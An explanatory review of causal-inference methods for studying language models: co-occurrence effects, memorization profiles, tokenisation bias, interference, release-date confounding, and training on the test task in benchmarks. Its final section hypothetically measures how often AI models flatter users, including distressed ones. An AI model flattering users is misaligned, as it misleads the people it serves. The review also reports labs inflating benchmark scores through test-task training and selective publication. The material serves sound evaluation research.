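Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, asked whether language models have learned facts or only repeat common associations. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together in its training text, regardless of what the rest of the sentence means. Researchers could test this directly by editing the text so that Obama appears more often with another city, retraining the model and repeating the prompt. Elazar and colleagues tried to estimate the result without retraining.

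The researchers started with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In it, facts about the world determine how often a subject and an object appear together. The facts, these counts and the available phrasings produce the training text. The text produces the model, and the model's answer depends on its weights and the question. The researchers drew the graph from their own knowledge of the field, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the graph.

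Their set-up has four parts:

- **The unit** is a subject, an object, a relation and a phrasing, such as Paris, France, "capital of" and "Paris is the capital of".
- **The treatment** is whether the object is the subject's most frequent companion, the one that shares the most sentences with it.
- **The outcome** is whether the model answers with that object.
- **The feature they adjust for** is the number of shared sentences, sorted into five bins from "0 or 1" to "more than 1,000".

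The estimated effect is the adjusted difference between treated and untreated objects, averaged over the bins. Within each question, the researchers matched each treated object with the object that appears next most often with the subject. They also included questions with a different meaning, for which the object that most often appears with the subject is probably wrong. For example, models had to complete both "Safari is a product of" and "Safari was sold to". A model that answers "Apple" to both is probably ignoring the verb.

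| Model | Estimated effect, percentage points |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 19.8 |
| 25 BERT models with different random seeds (average) | 17.8 |
| ALBERT, four sizes | 14.0 to 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.8 |
| The same kinds of model with random weights | −0.1 to 0.5 |

The effect varied greatly by relation. Averaged over the 25 BERT models, it was close to zero for people's occupations and 58 points for product manufacturers. It also depended on the training method. Elazar and colleagues trained the RoBERTa model on the same text as BERT, but the effect was less than a third as large as in BERT. They suggest this is because BERT and ALBERT, unlike RoBERTa, also learn to judge how sentences relate to each other.

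The models with random weights show that the set-up does not produce an effect by itself, and the 25 seeds show that the result is not an accident of one training run. Neither check can detect confounding, because all the trained models learned from the same text. Elazar and colleagues call unobserved confounding "the Achilles heel of most non-experimental studies", including their own, and leave sensitivity analysis to future work.

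The effect of retraining may differ from the 18-point estimate for three reasons. First, the researchers counted only shared sentences, but Paris and France also appear in neighbouring sentences and throughout articles on French history. If the models learned from those too, editing the shared sentences might change their answers by much less than 18 points. Second, the bins are coarse. Paris shares 31,535 sentences with France and 3,042 with Germany, but the adjustment treats these counts as equal because both exceed 1,000. Third, a model can name only one of the two objects in a matched pair, such as France or Germany. The estimate therefore mostly reflects how much more often models name the top companion than the runner-up, which is only indirect evidence of what retraining would do.

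### Memorization as a change over time

A model memorizes a passage to the extent that training on the passage improves its prediction of it. The simplest estimate compares how well the model predicts passages from its training data with how well it predicts passages it never trained on. But the two sets may differ in other ways, for instance if the developer removed duplicates only from the training data.

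Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used a design from economics called difference-in-differences, which allows for such differences. For passages that the model trained on at step g, the estimated memorization at a later step c is

[Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_g₋₁(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_g₋₁(∞)].

Here Ȳ is the average log-probability the model gives the passages at the step in the subscript, and ∞ marks the held-out passages. Suppose the average for the trained passages rises from −100 just before training to −92 afterwards, while the average for the held-out passages rises from −110 to −107. Comparing the two groups afterwards gives a difference of 15, but 10 of that existed before training. Difference-in-differences gives 8 − 3 = 5.

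The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that the trained passages would have improved as much as the held-out ones if the model had not been trained on them. It also assumes that training on a passage has no effect before it happens. A hidden difference between the groups cancels out if its influence stays constant, but not if it makes one group improve faster than the other. If the held-out set contains more computer code and the model is improving fastest at code, the estimate will be too low.

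Lesci and colleagues applied the design to Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's creators published its training data and many intermediate versions. The researchers sampled 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones, and measured them at 96 points during training. Larger models memorized more and kept it longer, while the smallest retained nothing detectable after the initial effect. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had forgotten many of the earlier passages and remembered the latest ones best. A developer who must train on sensitive text could therefore reduce memorization by using it early. The largest model's memorization pattern was also predictable from much smaller models.

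### The vocabulary cut-off

Language models read text in pieces called subwords, which come from a fixed vocabulary. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model reads it as one piece. Otherwise it might read "he" and "llo". In theory, a perfect model would give the word the same probability either way. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, measured how much including a word in the vocabulary changes the probability that real models give it. They could not simply compare words inside and outside the vocabulary, because common words are more likely to be in it.

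Their solution relies on how developers build vocabularies. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, a program repeatedly adds the pair of pieces that most often occur side by side, and stops when the vocabulary reaches a size that the developer chose in advance, such as 32,000. The 31,990th and 32,010th candidates are therefore very similar, except that only one of them gets in. A regression discontinuity design compares candidates near such a cut-off:

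E[Y | rank] = f(rank) + ψW.

Y is the average log-probability that the model gives to the characters, W is 1 if the candidate is in the vocabulary, f is a smooth curve (a straight line in the main analysis), and ψ is the jump at the cut-off. The main assumption is continuity, meaning that the average outcome would change smoothly with rank if there were no cut-off. Hidden features such as frequency or meaning can then affect the outcome without biasing the estimate, provided they don't jump at the cut-off. The vocabulary contains exactly the candidates ranked before the cut-off, so there is no overlap, but the design works without it.

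In a model with 57 million parameters, the researchers estimated an average log-probability of −7.72 for character strings with their own subword and −10.60 for those without, using a window of 5,000 subwords around the cut-off. Having its own subword therefore made a string about 17 times as probable in this model, compared with about 2.7 times in a model with 850 million parameters. The estimates were unstable with fewer than 500 subwords in the window but stable with at least 1,000 on each side.

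The estimate applies to candidates near the cut-off, and the effect could differ for very common words. Lesci and colleagues think the estimate holds further from the cut-off, because the outcome hardly varied with rank on either side. They had to train their own models, since even developers of open models rarely publish which subwords would have come next in the ranking.

### Interference between documents

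The co-occurrence, memorization and vocabulary studies all treat pieces of text as separate units, like patients in a drug study. But every document updates the same parameters, so training on one can change how well the model predicts another. Statisticians call this interference. The usual assumption rules it out by requiring that the outcome for unit i depend only on its own treatment:

Yᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = Yᵢ(aᵢ).

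According to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026), this assumption is questionable whenever researchers study units within a single training run, and the literature contains little discussion of it.

Whether interference matters depends on the question. Suppose a newspaper's articles would have an average log-probability of −100 if a model had trained on none of them. A developer trains the model on a random half. The average for that half rises to −90, and the average for the other half rises to −94 because those articles cover the same events in the same style. Comparing the halves gives an effect of 4, which is about right for adding one more article to the training data. But if the newspaper wants to know what its archive contributed, the answer for the trained half is 10. Random assignment does not fix this, because training on either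 half also raises the log-probability of the other.

Vocabularies have a similar problem. If "hello" has its own subword, the model sees "he" and "llo" less often in training, which may affect its predictions for other words that contain those pieces.

### Release date as a stand-in for training choices

Comparing published models avoids interference within a run, because each model is a separate unit. But companies often keep their training data secret, and other differences between the models may explain the results.

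Newer models need less computation in training to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but so could changes in training data, which developers have made more similar to benchmark tasks. König and colleagues describe calendar time as a prominent confounder in studies of such improvements, since architecture and data changed over the same years. A model's release date is the easiest feature to record and carries some information about the undisclosed data, but it carries just as much about everything else that changed. If all the models after a certain date have both the new architecture and the new kind of data, adjusting for the date can't separate their effects.

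Selective publication can add a further bias. König and colleagues cite evidence that some laboratories privately test many variants on a benchmark and publish only the best score. If a laboratory tests ten equally good variants and the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. A laboratory that tests only one variant doesn't get this advantage, so its training methods will look worse than they are.

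König and colleagues set out four questions to ask of any study that uses a cheaper substitute for retraining full-size models:

- **Statistical validity:** is the estimate reliable, given the size of the sample?
- **Internal validity:** does it reflect a causal effect?
- **External validity:** does the effect also hold for the model of interest?
- **Construct validity:** do the treatment and outcome match the question that the researchers meant to ask?

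An experiment on small models has strong internal validity, but its result may not hold for large models. Comparisons of published models can include large ones, but confounding threatens their internal validity. König and colleagues see substantial reason to believe that such comparisons violate the assumption of no confounding, yet write that the issue was "largely ignored". This is their judgement rather than a count of papers. They suspect that missing data are part of the reason, because researchers can't adjust for undisclosed training choices.

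### Fine-tuning every model before comparing

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found a way to deal with one undisclosed choice, "training on the test task", without observing it. The term includes any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training, such as adding multiple-choice questions to the data. Developers can do this without access to the benchmark's own questions.

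They compared 56 base models, which had not yet been through instruction or chat training, and divided them at November 2023. From about that time, developers' reports began to mention practices of this kind. The researchers then fitted the model

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

C is the computation used in training, c is the amount of computation below which models score no better than chance, r is the chance score, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023. The coefficient θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

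Next, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for mathematics. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between the two groups shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks, too small to be statistically significant.

A further test suggests that the newer models had learned the format rather than the answers. Two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, usually score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The researchers also presented the questions in multiple-choice format, with the options listed.

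| Benchmark | Usual format | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after fine-tuning all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The table gives the difference between newer and older models in percentage points. If the newer models had memorized the answers, they should have had an advantage in the usual format too.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked the method by fine-tuning older models on the task data and comparing them with the originals. The fine-tuned models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' advantage. After the researchers fine-tuned both groups on the task data, the differences on both benchmarks fell to 0.6 points.

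That check shows what the method does well and why it would mislead a developer who wants to know what training changed. The first round of fine-tuning did raise MMLU scores by 8.6 points, and the adjustment removed nearly all of that effect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wanted to remove it because they consider test preparation a distortion in comparisons between models. But if a developer gave an old and a new model the same additional training against flattery before comparing them, the two might flatter equally often even if the new model had flattered users much less in deployment. König and colleagues make this objection in terms of construct validity, saying that the question shifts from how pretraining affects capability to how easily a model adapts to the test.

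The method also assumes that task training saturates, so a model that started with more of it gains little from the extra round. Old and new models match closely after that round, which is some evidence of saturation, though not proof.

The comparison can also depend on the choice of fine-tuning data. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend making it standard to fine-tune all models before benchmarking them. But *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that on reasoning tasks, different training sets can give the same base model substantially different scores. It proposes a form of reinforcement learning that needs no such training set. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that suitable data may be expensive or unavailable for many tasks.

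### From training choices to deployment context

Unlike hidden deployment context, undisclosed training choices are usually known to somebody. A company can look up what data it used, but a user's reason for asking may not be recorded anywhere. Disclosure would therefore solve much of the problem for outsiders, and developers comparing their own models don't have it.

Undisclosed training choices and hidden deployment context also cause different errors. If a developer replays the same complete inputs on two models, undisclosed training choices don't bias the estimated difference in behaviour, but they make it unclear which change in training caused it. If an analyst compares logged uses instead, hidden context can bias the estimate itself. An analyst can't adjust for hundreds of proxies with a sample of 56 models, but often can with a log of millions of uses.

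Regression discontinuity could be useful when a router sends every message above some score to the new model. The two models then receive no messages with the same score, but messages just above and just below the threshold should be similar. Suppose a router scores messages for distress from 0 to 1, the scores are evenly spread, and the threshold is 0.7. The old model's flattery rate rises steadily from 10% at a score of 0 to 30% just below the threshold. The new model's rate rises steadily from 24% just above the threshold to 36% at a score of 1. On average, the new model flatters in 30% of its answers and the old one in 20%, so the raw difference is +10 points. At the threshold, however, the new model lowers flattery by 6 points. This method requires that the developer stored the score and that nothing else, such as the product's instructions, changes at 0.7. The estimate is also weak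 evidence about the new model's effect on calm messages, which score far below the threshold.

Difference-in-differences suits a release that reaches some customers before others, because it removes lasting differences between the groups. But whether the groups' trends are parallel can depend on the scale. Suppose flattery falls from 10% to 6% among business customers, who receive the new model, and from 20% to 16% among consumers, who keep the old one. Both rates fell by 4 percentage points, so the estimated effect on that scale is zero. But the consumer rate fell by a fifth, and the same proportional fall would have brought the business rate to 8%, so on the proportional scale the new model appears to have lowered it by a further 2 points. Data from several earlier months may show which kind of trend the two groups usually share.

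Interference is usually a smaller problem in deployment than in training, because answering one user does not change a stateless model's answer to another. It can still occur when agents work in the same environment. If an agent running the new model fixes a bug in a company's code, an agent running the old model may have an easier task the next day, which would make the old model look better than it would have on its own.
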